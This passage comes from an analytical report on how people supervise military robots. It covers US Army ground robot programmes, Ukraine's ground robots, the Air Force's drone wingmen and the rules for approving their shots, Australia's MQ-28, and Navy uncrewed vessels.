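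Cost mattered less in the decision to cancel than the expected saving suggests. The Army expected to free up about $2.5 billion over five years by cancelling the vehicle and its navigation system. General Dynamics had offered to finish the development work it had already started for $35 million, or 1.4% of that sum. The Army could have afforded this and would have learned more about off-road driving, but it would still have had no approved vehicle for the navigation system.

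### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

When the Army tried again, with the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), it began with experiments. The RCV was to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. The Congressional Research Service report *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a plan from January 2019 for three sizes. The Army would accept losing the light version, of up to 10 tons, in combat. The heavy version, of up to 30 tons, was supposed to survive as well as a crewed vehicle. Operators would ride in crewed vehicles nearby, and the Army hoped that one operator might eventually control several robots.

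In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado tried out four robots converted from M113 armoured carriers and armed with machine guns. They controlled the robots from two modified Bradley fighting vehicles, each carrying six people (Lacdan, 2020, *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*). That is three people per robot, including the Bradley crews. If two soldiers in each Bradley operated the vehicle itself, two were left for each robot.

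Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who led the Army's team for new combat vehicles, called the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional" and said it let soldiers stay under cover. Driving was harder. A robot's sensors could not tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep, much the same weakness that the National Research Council had found in 2002. One sergeant complained that operators could not see downwards on steep slopes, where the vehicle might roll over. Another said that a crew of two could cope with the extra work, but that the frantic pace of using the all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate.

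The radio had a range of up to 2,000 metres, but less in dense forest. This limits how much safety the robot can provide, because many anti-tank missiles reach 4 kilometres or more. An enemy who spots the robot may also be able to hit the Bradley behind it, which carries six people.

Army engineers worked on the radio link the following spring in New Jersey. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (Douglas, 2021) describes how they mounted radios on vehicles and drove them through urban, open and wooded terrain under simulated electronic attack. Directional antennas strengthened the signal towards friendly forces and reduced the effect of jammers. The engineers also wanted to know how much bandwidth they could give each group of vehicles. Even with better antennas, a platoon's robots have to share the available radio spectrum if they all send video at once.

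A larger trial followed at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022, with 12 robots and six control vehicles facing soldiers who played the enemy. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) reports that the Army had concluded from the Colorado trial that a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement all needed to mature before the robots would make a unit more effective. A two-person crew could drive, shoot and communicate from a crewed fighting vehicle, but would need technology to reduce the mental effort on long missions.

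These trials improved on FCS because soldiers could criticise the robots before the Army settled the design. An officer who helped write the requirements said soldiers' feedback had defined every requirement, and warned that a useless or unreliable robot "will rarely leave the motor pool".

However, the Army did not get the promised reduction in personnel. Both early trials had one control vehicle for every two robots, while the unit that tested robots in 2024 wanted three control vehicles for every two robots. The control vehicles may have differed in size, so the number of soldiers per robot may not have tripled, but the change was still the opposite of what the Army had hoped for.

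Off-road driving remained the main technical problem. After an assessment of the software in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The January 2025 edition of *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* quotes another official as saying that soldiers often had to intervene. Each intervention takes up an operator's time, and may do so when the operator should be looking for the enemy, so poor off-road driving also makes operators worse at identifying targets.

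The Army and its suppliers disagreed about how to solve this. The Army was developing its own modular library of driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, so that it could combine several companies' work and use it on different vehicles. Companies complained that the Army was too attached to the software and was assembling its robot piece by piece, without a clear plan for choosing radios and other essential parts. The Senate Armed Services Committee also urged the Army to reconsider its spending on the software. Army officials replied that they were spreading their risks, and that only use in the field would make the robots work. Their approach could have protected the Army from depending on one supplier, but it left the Army responsible for making all the parts work together.

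Meanwhile, the Army had replaced the three planned sizes with one common vehicle. Four companies built prototypes, and the Army planned to make a production decision in 2027 and deliver robots to the first unit in 2028. Textron's Ripsaw M3 won the competition in March 2025, according to sources quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say*.

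The Army never signed the expected contract for the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV). Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported that on 1 May 2025 the general in charge of ground combat programmes wrote to staff that the RCV "will stop development". Army leaders had included it among the cuts in an exercise to move 8% of the budget to higher priorities. An Army source said that the Army still needed such robots but did not want to depend on one supplier and pay almost $3 million for each.

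Two senior defence officials later confirmed the cancellation, according to Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. The Congressional Research Service instead interpreted the decision as a move towards a cheaper approach. Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reports that Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake" and asked the Army secretary to review it.

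### Technology, requirements or money?

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have happened if the Army had solved one problem and left the others.

More money alone would not have saved FCS. It could have paid for more years of work on the radios and sensors, but a light vehicle would still have been vulnerable to a large mine. Mature technology would have helped much more, by making the costs predictable and giving Congress working machines to judge. The Army might still have found it too expensive to equip 15 brigades. Technology was the underlying problem, and the programme was too expensive to continue until that problem was solved.

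For ANS, the missing requirement probably mattered most. The technology was incomplete but far ahead of most other military ground robot projects of the time, and finishing the work in progress would have cost little. With a validated requirement, the Red Team's finding that other systems could do similar things might have led to a competition between them. However, immature technology had also weakened the case for a requirement, because there was little reason to rush a robot to the front when its sensors could not detect the bombs it was meant to find.

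The Army's immediate reasons for stopping the RCV were its price and a wish to avoid a single supplier. Officials had known about the poor off-road driving for most of a year and had still gone ahead with choosing a winner, but the problem probably made the robot easier to cut. The price of almost $3 million also didn't fit the original idea of an expendable scout, because a commander who has four of them may hesitate to risk one to find out whether an enemy is round the corner.

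All three programmes ended before the Army could operationally test a finished system. The RCV trials gave useful evidence about crews and radios, but they used prototypes whose faults the Army was still trying to find. After more than 20 years, the Army had little independent evidence of how well ordinary soldiers can supervise a large armed robot.

### Ukraine's cheaper robots

Ukraine avoided many of these problems by requiring less of its robots, most of which are small and driven remotely by a person. They carried out more than 10,000 missions in April 2026, mostly to deliver supplies and do other logistical work, according to The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026). They carried out about 7,000 in January, according to a Ukrainian press release cited by DefenseScoop (2026). Ukraine planned to order 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, according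 to eWeek's *Ukraine Plans 25,000 Ground Robots as Battlefield Automation Accelerates* (2026), and wants them eventually to handle all supply runs at the front.

Ukraine clearly needed ground robots because it was short of soldiers and drones made it extremely dangerous to drive a truck to the front. The technology was adequate because the job was limited. Inside Unmanned Systems' *War of the Robots* points out that the nearly static front lets cheap robots travel short distances along fairly predictable routes. It gives the price of one model as $35,000, so an army could buy about 85 for the price of one RCV.

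A small supply carrier can't do the job of a 10-ton armed scout, and Ukrainian methods might fail in a fast advance across unfamiliar country. The mission counts also don't show how many robots arrived, or how many people it took to run them. The Ukrainian approach saves lives more than labour, because each robot needs its own driver.

Remote-controlled robots also depend on their radio links. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by the Milwaukee Independent, says that communications limits have restricted Russia's use of ground robots. Ukraine's numbers are good evidence that an army can get a lot of use out of robots with little autonomy, but weaker evidence that the Americans were wrong to work on off-road autonomy, which would help most where the radio fails.

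Some in the US Army would like to copy Ukraine's approach. The US Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* argues that infantry could send supplies forward by robot without a crew or an escort, and that losing a robot would be relatively cheap. But many American robots are still more complicated than the ones Ukraine buys, according to Croxton's *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (2026).

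### What the Army is buying in 2026

The Army's current programmes are mostly for transport. The one closest to the Ukrainian model is Infantry Last Tactical Mile, for robots that bring supplies to the front line and carry wounded soldiers back. The Army chose six companies in August 2026 (John, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, 2026), and each will deliver four prototypes (Breaking Defense, *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*, 2026). Some entries are adapted from commercial vehicles. Overland AI, for example, is offering its driving software on a modified Polaris off-road buggy.

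The Army is also buying driving software separately from vehicles. In August 2025 it gave Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI about $15.5 million in total to fit their commercial systems to existing infantry vehicles, with soldiers due to try them in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). If one company's software drives badly, the Army can try another's on the same vehicle. This is a cheaper way to learn than choosing one company to supply a whole robot.

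The Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, which lets logistics trucks drive without a crew, may be the project furthest along. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) describes $14.8 million in awards to three companies for four prototypes each, with options for a total of 41. By June 2026 the Army was seeking a ten-year production contract, according to Army Contracting Command's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). The Army did not invite competing bids, because the contract follows on from the prototype work.

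The Army also has plans for a medium-sized carrier. Shephard's *US Army moves towards calls for bids for medium UGV as* reports that the Army expected to invite bids in mid-2026 but had not yet released the requirements. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that in December the Army announced plans to try supply robots in Arctic conditions at Camp Ripley in Minnesota. Snow can hide a ditch from a camera and change how a vehicle brakes, so a robot that drives well in Texas may need much more help in Minnesota.

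The Army still has armed robots. DefenseScoop reported that in April 2026 the 101st Airborne Division used a six-wheeled robot called the Hunter Wolf to carry cargo during an exercise in Louisiana, and that its troops also used a version with a heavy machine gun, which a soldier operated remotely. The Directive does not apply to the unarmed version, so an army that buys a fleet of cargo robots can have most of what it needs for armed ones before the rules on weapons apply.

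The schedule for Infantry Last Tactical Mile is encouraging because an Army unit is due to assess the prototypes in early 2027, before the Army decides on production. Usually, the most realistic trials come after the first production batch. The assessment would be more useful if it recorded how often a soldier had to take over, how long each intervention took and how many people each robot kept busy. But with only four prototypes from each company, it could easily miss a fault that appears once in several hundred trips.

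Casualty evacuation should have a separate trial. When a supply robot loses its link, it can usually stop and wait, and the worst likely result is the loss of the vehicle and some ammunition. If a robot carrying a wounded soldier stops, it could leave someone who cannot walk in view of enemy drones. Driving on without a link is also risky, because the route may have become impassable or the aid station may have moved. Designers need a different rule for each kind of load, and soldiers loading a casualty need to know which rule the robot will follow.

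## How do people control drone wingmen?

The US Air Force is buying robots that can get around more easily than the Army's could, because they don't have to cross rough ground. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from a fighter pilot or an operator on the ground. The two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The first batch will carry missiles and mainly fight other aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the service eventually wants around 1,000 CCAs of various kinds. The Air Force says it is meeting its goal of paying no more than about $30 million for each of the first ones, a third of the price of an F-35 fighter.

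A pilot cannot fly a jet and steer a drone by joystick at the same time, so software flies the drone while the pilot supervises. The programme divides this software into a mission autonomy layer, which determines how the drone carries out a tactical task, and a flight autonomy layer, which keeps the drone flying safely.

### From an order to a turn

Suppose an F-22 pilot suspects enemy aircraft are behind a mountain ridge 60 kilometres ahead. The pilot marks the area on a tablet and chooses a search task, and the tablet sends a short message to the drone.

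The drone's mission software then works out how to search. It might send the drone round the northern end of the ridge, keep it clear of a known missile site and switch on its radar only at the corner. Shield AI, one of the companies writing such software, advertises that its product can reroute around no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. The mission software sends each step to the flight software as something like a heading, a height and a speed. The flight software, which includes the autopilot, then moves the control surfaces and adjusts engine power to follow these instructions. It also handles take-off and landing.

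| Stage | In this example | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Search behind the ridge | Pilot or ground operator |
| Plan | Go round the northern end, radar on at the corner | Mission autonomy |
| Flying | Bank left, add power | Flight autonomy |
| Sighting | Two aircraft, possibly hostile | Software reports them; a person judges |
| Shot | One missile at the aircraft on the left | A person approves; software carries out the firing sequence |

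The pilot sees where the drone goes but does not choose the route. If the drone changes course, the pilot has to guess whether the software has detected a danger, misread the order or lost track of the drone's position.

The Air Force tested this chain in February 2026 with an operator on the ground. Sidekick, Collins Aerospace's mission software, flew a Vengeance for more than four hours while the operator sent it commands. General Atomics, which makes the drone, reported that it carried them out "with high accuracy". Military Times (2026) describes this as the aircraft's first semi-autonomous mission. The flight is good evidence that orders reach the drone and that the software can act on them, but weaker evidence that a pilot could control a wingman while flying, because the operator on the ground had no other aircraft to fly.

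### Who approves the shot

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most critical weapon programmes, says that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

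Both statements can be true if a person decides to fire and the software does the rest, such as moving the drone into position, passing the target's location to the missile and launching it. But whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the parameters a pilot may set. If the pilot picks out one bomber and allows a shot once it comes within 50 kilometres, the software chooses only when to fire, and under the Directive the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot allows a shot at any fast aircraft that comes from the east in the next ten minutes, the drone selects the target, which would make it an autonomous weapon even though a pilot pressed a button first. The Air Force's promise seems to exclude the second arrangement, but would be clearer if the service said how wide the parameters can be.

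It should also specify how long an approval lasts. Two jets flying towards each other at 900 kilometres an hour each get 15 kilometres closer in 30 seconds. In that time, a friendly fighter may have crossed between them, or the bomber may have turned for home over a busy airway.

The drones have fired live missiles in two announced tests. In July a Fury launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that a Vengeance did the same in November over the China Lake weapons range in California, this time from an internal bay. Before each shot, the Air Force flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check how it handled, then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon.

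Both missiles flew at a target that existed only as data. The tests show that a person's command can reach the missile and that the missile can leave the aircraft safely. They give almost no evidence of how well an operator can decide whether a blip on a screen is an enemy, which is the hardest part of the job, because everyone involved knew what the target was.

Operators can also lose their radio link to a drone. The Air Force says that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but no one can guarantee this against an enemy with good jammers. Shield AI advertises that aircraft with its software can complete missions "without human intervention". These claims are compatible only if a drone that loses its link may still fly, search and return but may not shoot. Jamming would then prevent a CCA from shooting, which is a good argument for controlling the drones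 from a nearby fighter, because a short link is harder to jam than a long one.

### One company's software in another's aircraft

The maker of a CCA supplies its flight software, but a different company can supply the mission software. A standard owned by the Air Force, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), makes this possible. Standards like this fix how the two layers of software exchange information. For instance, one might set the formats in which mission software requests a turn and the aircraft reports its fuel and faults. Programmers can then write mission software without knowing how a particular drone moves its tail.

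Companies that want to sell mission software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) have to follow an open architecture standard. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) says the standard is meant to prevent "vendor lock", in which only the original supplier can change a system.

The February flights were part of a trial of A-GRA that paired Collins with the Vengeance and Shield AI with the Fury. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that testing the standard with several companies "proves that we are not locked into a single solution". The trial was weaker evidence than that at the time, because each company had worked with only one aircraft and neither had shown that its software could run on the other's. Shield AI also said the day after the announcement that it expected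 its first test flights on the Fury "in the coming months". The company's earlier work is better evidence. Its software had already flown a General Atomics drone, a Navy target drone and an Airbus helicopter, which shows that mission software can move between very different aircraft, although not that it can do so cheaply through A-GRA.

The Air Force is using the standard to run a contest. In June 2026 it gave Anduril, Shield AI and Collins six months to improve their mission software. It plans to keep one or two of them for another six months and make a final choice in summer 2027. That choice may not be permanent because, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, the service can buy licences from any of six approved companies at any point over six years.

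This is a sensible way to buy software, but it makes it harder for people to predict what the software will do. A pilot might order a drone to protect a tanker, the large aircraft that refuels the others. One company's software might keep the drone between the tanker and any threat, while another's might send it out to meet the threat. Both would be reasonable readings of the order, and both could follow A-GRA perfectly, because a common message format does not determine tactics. The aircraft would look the same after a change of software, and the tablet might too. A pilot who had spent a year with the first program would look for the drone in the wrong place and might even take it for an enemy.

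An operator's experience with a CCA is partly specific to one version of its mission software. A squadron that changes software supplier needs to retrain its pilots and ground operators, mostly on orders that the new software interprets differently. The tablet should also show which program each drone is running, because a mixed fleet may use two. Changing the software also means more work for testers, because the Directive requires extra tests when a weapon's operating states change.

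If engineers build the approval step into the mission software, every new supplier has to write it again and the Air Force has to check it each time. Putting it in a separate part of the aircraft would be safer, provided mission software can send launch requests to that part but cannot alter it. The Air Force could then test that part thoroughly once for each type of aircraft, and a new supplier's mistake would be less likely to cause an unapproved launch.

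Operators will have some influence over the choice of software. The Air Force says it will pay the full licence fee only if the product meets its users' needs and takes account of their feedback. That gives companies a reason to fix an irritating screen quickly. These terms could also reward software that pilots enjoy over software that helps them catch mistakes, so the Air Force should measure errors as well as satisfaction.

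### The crash in April

On 6 April 2026, a Vengeance crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May.

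An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to predict how it will respond. A heavier plane must go faster to fly safely, so one that is 20% heavier than the software assumes needs about 10% more speed. The centre of gravity is the point around which the plane balances. If it is further back than the software assumes, the same movement of the tail lifts the nose more sharply, and the autopilot may overcorrect each time. There may be time to recover at high altitude, but just after take-off the plane has very little height to lose.

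General Atomics did not give the size or direction of the error in its statement. A supervising operator could probably have done little about it, because CCA operators assign tasks rather than fly with a stick, and a person on the ground might need several seconds just to see that something was wrong. People who hand over the flying also lose most of their ability to rescue the aircraft from a fault in the flight software, so they have to rely on the engineers and testers.

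The fault also had nothing to do with mission autonomy, which *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* in Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the "AI pilot", so improving that layer would not have prevented it. Weight and balance will keep changing in service as the drone burns fuel and fires weapons. Launching an AIM-120 instantly removes about 160 kilograms. The November shot is therefore mildly reassuring about the flight software too, although a single launch tests only one combination of fuel, speed and load.

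The Air Force kept flying the Fury while the Vengeance was grounded. That same week, its Experimental Operations Unit, set up in 2025 to work out how to use CCAs, ran several sorties from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* quotes the unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, saying that each sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" in charge. Testing with operators is useful because engineers tend to avoid mistakes that ordinary users make. However, the exercise was mainly about deploying and maintaining the drones, so it showed little about how a pilot would fight alongside one.

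### Two jobs in one cockpit

The F-22 will be the first aircraft whose pilots command CCAs. It has one seat, so the same person flies the fighter, watches for threats, talks on the radio and supervises the drones.

Companies and the Air Force began practising with a stand-in, the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command one in flight, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22 and took part in the demonstration, referred to "simple and intuitive interfaces" for single-seat aircraft. An F-22 and an MQ-20 flew another teaming exercise in February 2026. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes a later demonstration that also used a tablet, this time to link an F-35 to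 an MQ-20 beyond the line of sight.

CCAs flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighters did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that this changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single Fury. The Fury's software carried them out by flying sharp manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several CCAs had flown together for the first time and practised long-range air combat tactics under Shield AI's software.

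These flights show that a pilot can command a drone, but not whether the pilot can do so while fighting. Even a simple tablet may demand attention at a dangerous moment. At 900 kilometres an hour a fighter covers 250 metres a second, so a pilot who looks down at a tablet for four seconds flies a kilometre without looking outside.

A pilot who is also flying a fighter can supervise fewer drones than an operator with no other job. Suppose each drone works alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. By the fan-out formula, a dedicated operator could supervise at most six. A fighter pilot who can spare only 15 seconds in each minute has time for one drone, but not two. When Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, set the goal of 1,000 CCAs in 2023, the working assumption was two for each of 500 advanced fighters. To supervise two, the pilot in this example would need drones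 that each took no more than 7.5 seconds of attention a minute. Better mission software might achieve that on a quiet patrol, but probably not in a fight, when both drones report targets at the same time.

Simulator evidence gives reason for caution. Even with no aircraft of their own to fly, Cummings and Mitchell's participants left problems they hadn't noticed unaddressed for more than four minutes on average. A CCA at 900 kilometres an hour would cover over 60 kilometres in that time, though the comparison is rough because the simulation was sped up. In some ways, the overloaded tank gunner in the US Army's models is a closer match for a pilot controlling CCAs.

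The Air Force could largely settle how many drones each pilot should control by running simulator trials before it forms its squadrons. Pilots would fly the same mission alone, then with one, two and four drones. Researchers would count the threats they missed, the bad shots they approved and how often they were shot down. If pilots were more effective with two drones but more likely to be shot down with four, the Air Force could assign two to each pilot.

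Pilots can also get help from the ground. In August 2026, five companies took portable CCA control posts to an air base in Springfield, Ohio, for trials, according to the U.S. Air Force. A ground operator might handle take-off and the flight to the battle area, then pass the drone to a pilot for the fight. They would need a clear handover procedure. If each believes the other is in charge, the drone may circle without orders, or a request to fire may go to the wrong person.

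### Australia's MQ-28

Australia has tried another approach, giving control of the drone to someone who does not also have to fly an aircraft. Its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, is also a jet drone meant to accompany crewed aircraft. In December 2025, one shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 missile. By Boeing's account, a two-seat F/A-18F fighter tracked the target, and an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail authorised the shot. The Wedgetail is a converted airliner with a large radar and a team of operators at consoles. An operator on the ground had handed control of the MQ-28 to the Wedgetail.

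An operator at a console in a Wedgetail can watch the drone continuously, with a bigger screen and a wider radar picture than a fighter pilot has, and can ask colleagues for help. Whoever approves a shot is therefore more likely to have checked the target properly. But the Wedgetail is a converted airliner that is easy to find and cannot defend itself, so it has to stay well back from the fighting, which makes its link to the drone longer and easier to jam. There are also far fewer Wedgetails than fighters.

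The Australian test went further than the American ones in that the missile had a real aircraft to hit. But the aircraft was a target drone over an empty range, agreed in advance to be the enemy, so the Australian operator did not have to tell friend from foe either. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes that Turkey has also carried out a test firing with a drone of this kind.

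The two arrangements could work together. A fighter pilot could direct the drone's movements while an operator at a console, in the air or on the ground, checked the target and approved the shot. The pilot would still make the faster decisions, but the operator would make the one that needs the most care. Talking to each other would take them some seconds, a delay that is acceptable at long range but may not be when the enemy is close.

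### Did the Air Force buy too early?

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts to develop and produce a total of at least 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. At up to $30 million each, 150 would cost up to $4.5 billion. The Air Force now wants at least 500 of this first type by 2032, according to Rogoway.

In May General Atomics was still describing some of its work as technology maturation, a phase that normally ends before engineering development begins. In June the Air Force ordered engineering development and production together, before any fighter pilot had controlled either model in flight. An F-22 first flew with a Fury almost four months after the order, and that flight involved one drone. Jacquelyn Schneider, who researches autonomous systems at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Aerospace America before the decision that the question was "how these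 things work together" and had never been whether an uncrewed fighter was cheaper than a crewed one.

Helfrich said that awarding the contracts four months ahead of schedule showed that the aircraft were mature enough. The early award is less of an achievement than it sounds, because on the original schedule the Air Force would have signed at about the time of the F-22 flight and could have considered its result.

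The Air Force's general defence is that it would rather take risks in testing than in war. After the April crash, Helfrich said in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". This is convincing for the aircraft themselves, because a test crash destroys one uncrewed drone and engineers may learn more from it than from months of cautious flying. It is less convincing for teaming, because a pilot's overload is less obvious than a crash. Unless testers look for it with realistic missions and good records, it will first appear in combat.

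A better reply is that the Air Force had not chosen its mission software, which affects a pilot's workload more than any other part of the drone. Companies are still competing to supply it, and it can change after the aircraft are built. If teaming turns out badly, the service can rewrite the software, redesign the tablet or command the drones from the ground. The Air Force is in a stronger position than the Army was, because an Army robot that drives badly off-road may need new sensors as well as new code. The MQ-20 flights had also given pilots some practice before June.

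But some decisions are harder to reverse. The radio and its antennas are part of the aircraft, and the F-22 will not get a second seat. The number of drones per fighter also determines how many bases, mechanics and ground operators the Air Force needs. If the Air Force buys two CCAs per fighter but a pilot can manage only one in a fight, half of the drones will be on the ground or under somebody else's control.

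Some critics doubt the concept altogether. Schneider thinks that CCAs are too few to provide mass and not good enough to win on quality, and would prefer smaller, cheaper machines in far greater numbers. That may be right on cost, but it would make supervision harder, because a pilot who struggles with two drones cannot check the targets of 50. Travis Sharp, a defence budget analyst, warns that CCAs staying close to fighters in dangerous airspace will need more stealth and more autonomy, which would quickly make them expensive.

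The CCA programme has received little outside scrutiny. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a dozen Air Force programmes individually, but not CCA. GAO recommended that programmes on the Pentagon's rapid route start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The CCA programme comes close to the second option by buying its mission software separately from the aircraft.

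The contracts cover three batches, and Helfrich said the number of aircraft the Air Force orders from each company will depend partly on how well the company delivers. The service could also make the size of the later batches depend on how many drones a pilot can safely command in realistic exercises. It already has a similar rule for the software, which it pays for in full only if the users are satisfied.

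## How are uncrewed naval vessels supervised?

The US Navy wants uncrewed vessels that can cross an ocean and stay at sea for weeks, whereas the Air Force's drone wingmen fly for a few hours and land where mechanics can inspect them. People can supervise a surface vessel by satellite or radio for most of a voyage, but an undersea vehicle is out of contact for much of its mission. Its operators therefore have to make most of their decisions before it leaves.

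### Engines without engineers

On a crewed ship, engineers change filters, tighten leaking joints and keep a failing pump running until the ship reaches port. The operator of an uncrewed vessel may be a thousand miles away, watching the oil pressure fall on a screen. The operator cannot repair anything, and can slow the engine, switch to a spare or turn the vessel for home only if the builder has provided for this.

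Congress has long worried about whether engines will hold up on ocean crossings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The fiscal 2026 defence act requires contracts to build medium and large uncrewed surface vessels to include a 720-hour (30-day) demonstration without maintenance on the propulsion or electrical systems. At 10 knots, a vessel would cover 7,200 nautical miles in that time, enough to cross the Pacific but not to return.

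One successful run is limited evidence that an engine is reliable, because an engine that breaks down at random once every 30 days on average has a 37% chance of finishing the test. The law also allows testing on land, where the engine isn't exposed to the rolling of a hull.

The same act barred the Navy from ordering the first version of one planned class until the Navy secretary certified that the vessels would not have systems to support a crew. Leaving out bunks and toilets saves space and money, but it also makes it harder to send engineers along on a risky crossing.

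### Collision rules and remote operators

The international collision regulations of 1972, written for vessels with somebody on the bridge, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. Cameras and microphones can pick up the same sights and sounds, but a person or a program still has to interpret them, and it is legally debatable whether a program counts as a lookout.

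The steering rules are harder to program than they look. When the paths of two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep clear, and the other must at first hold its course and speed. If the first vessel does not give way, the second may manoeuvre, and eventually must. Software can calculate both paths precisely, but a sailor can also notice that everyone on a fishing boat is busy with the nets, or call the other ship and ask what it intends to do.

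A remote operator, ashore or on a crewed ship, can manage much of an uncrewed vessel's operation through supervisory control. The operator sets a route, and the vessel follows it and sends back its position, engine readings and a list of nearby ships, with pictures when the link allows. The operator takes over when the software cannot identify something, when another ship behaves oddly or calls on the radio, when machinery fails, or when the vessel enters a harbour.

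Operators usually have more time to respond at sea than on land. Suppose a vessel doing 15 knots meets a container ship approaching head-on at 20. If the vessel's radar detects the ship 10 nautical miles away, the operator has about 17 minutes. But a wooden fishing boat may give a poor radar echo and first show up on camera a mile ahead. Even if the boat is stationary, the operator then has only four minutes, and the vessel needs some of that time to turn. In a crowded strait there might be several such boats at once, and an operator watching five vessels would soon fall behind.

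A naval vessel's radar and video transmissions can reveal its position, so a commander who needs it to stay hidden may order it to limit them. The operator then gets only short, occasional reports. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), a statement to the Senate, Rebecca Gassler and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque promise that crewed ships will "assure command and control" of robotic vessels in the hardest combat conditions. Gassler ran the Navy's office for robotic systems at the time, and Trinque sets the requirements for surface ships. Keeping a crewed ship nearby shortens the radio link but puts its crew closer to the fighting.

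*To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, quotes Trinque as saying that the vessels "require trained professional sailors". Some operators will be company employees, however. Gassler told the senators that the Navy had recently extended a contract for a vessel that a company owns and operates, and had hired companies under two other contracts to help operate government vessels. Using company operators seems reasonable for patrols with cameras, but if a vessel is armed, whoever approves a shot should be in the military chain of command.

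### Why undersea vehicles act alone

Seawater absorbs most radio signals, including those from navigation satellites. An undersea vehicle can communicate by sound, but sound carries far less data than radio and travels at about 1,500 metres a second. At a range of 30 kilometres, a message and its reply take 40 seconds, twice the 20 seconds that the operator of the armed scout on land had to make the whole decision. An enemy may also hear the signals.

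The vehicle can instead come up at set times and raise an antenna. Suppose it does this every 12 hours and travels at 3 knots, covering 36 nautical miles between reports. If the operator learns an hour after one report that a fishing fleet has moved into the area, the operator has to wait another 11 hours to order the vehicle to stay away.

This arrangement can work well for finding mines. A vehicle can survey the seabed with sonar and return, and people can study the images before anyone sends an explosive charge. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said in October that the Navy has used undersea vehicles to help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*).

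Because ships move, a vehicle attacking them while out of contact would usually have to select its own target, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Directive. Several vehicles would also struggle to avoid attacking the same ship. Trinque told the Senate Armed Services Committee that coordination is harder under water because the vehicles cannot rely on radio as drones in the air do.

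### Two accidents in 2025

Drone boats are small, fast surface vessels that their operators can normally reach by radio. They still had two accidents in Navy tests within weeks of each other, Reuters reported in August 2025.

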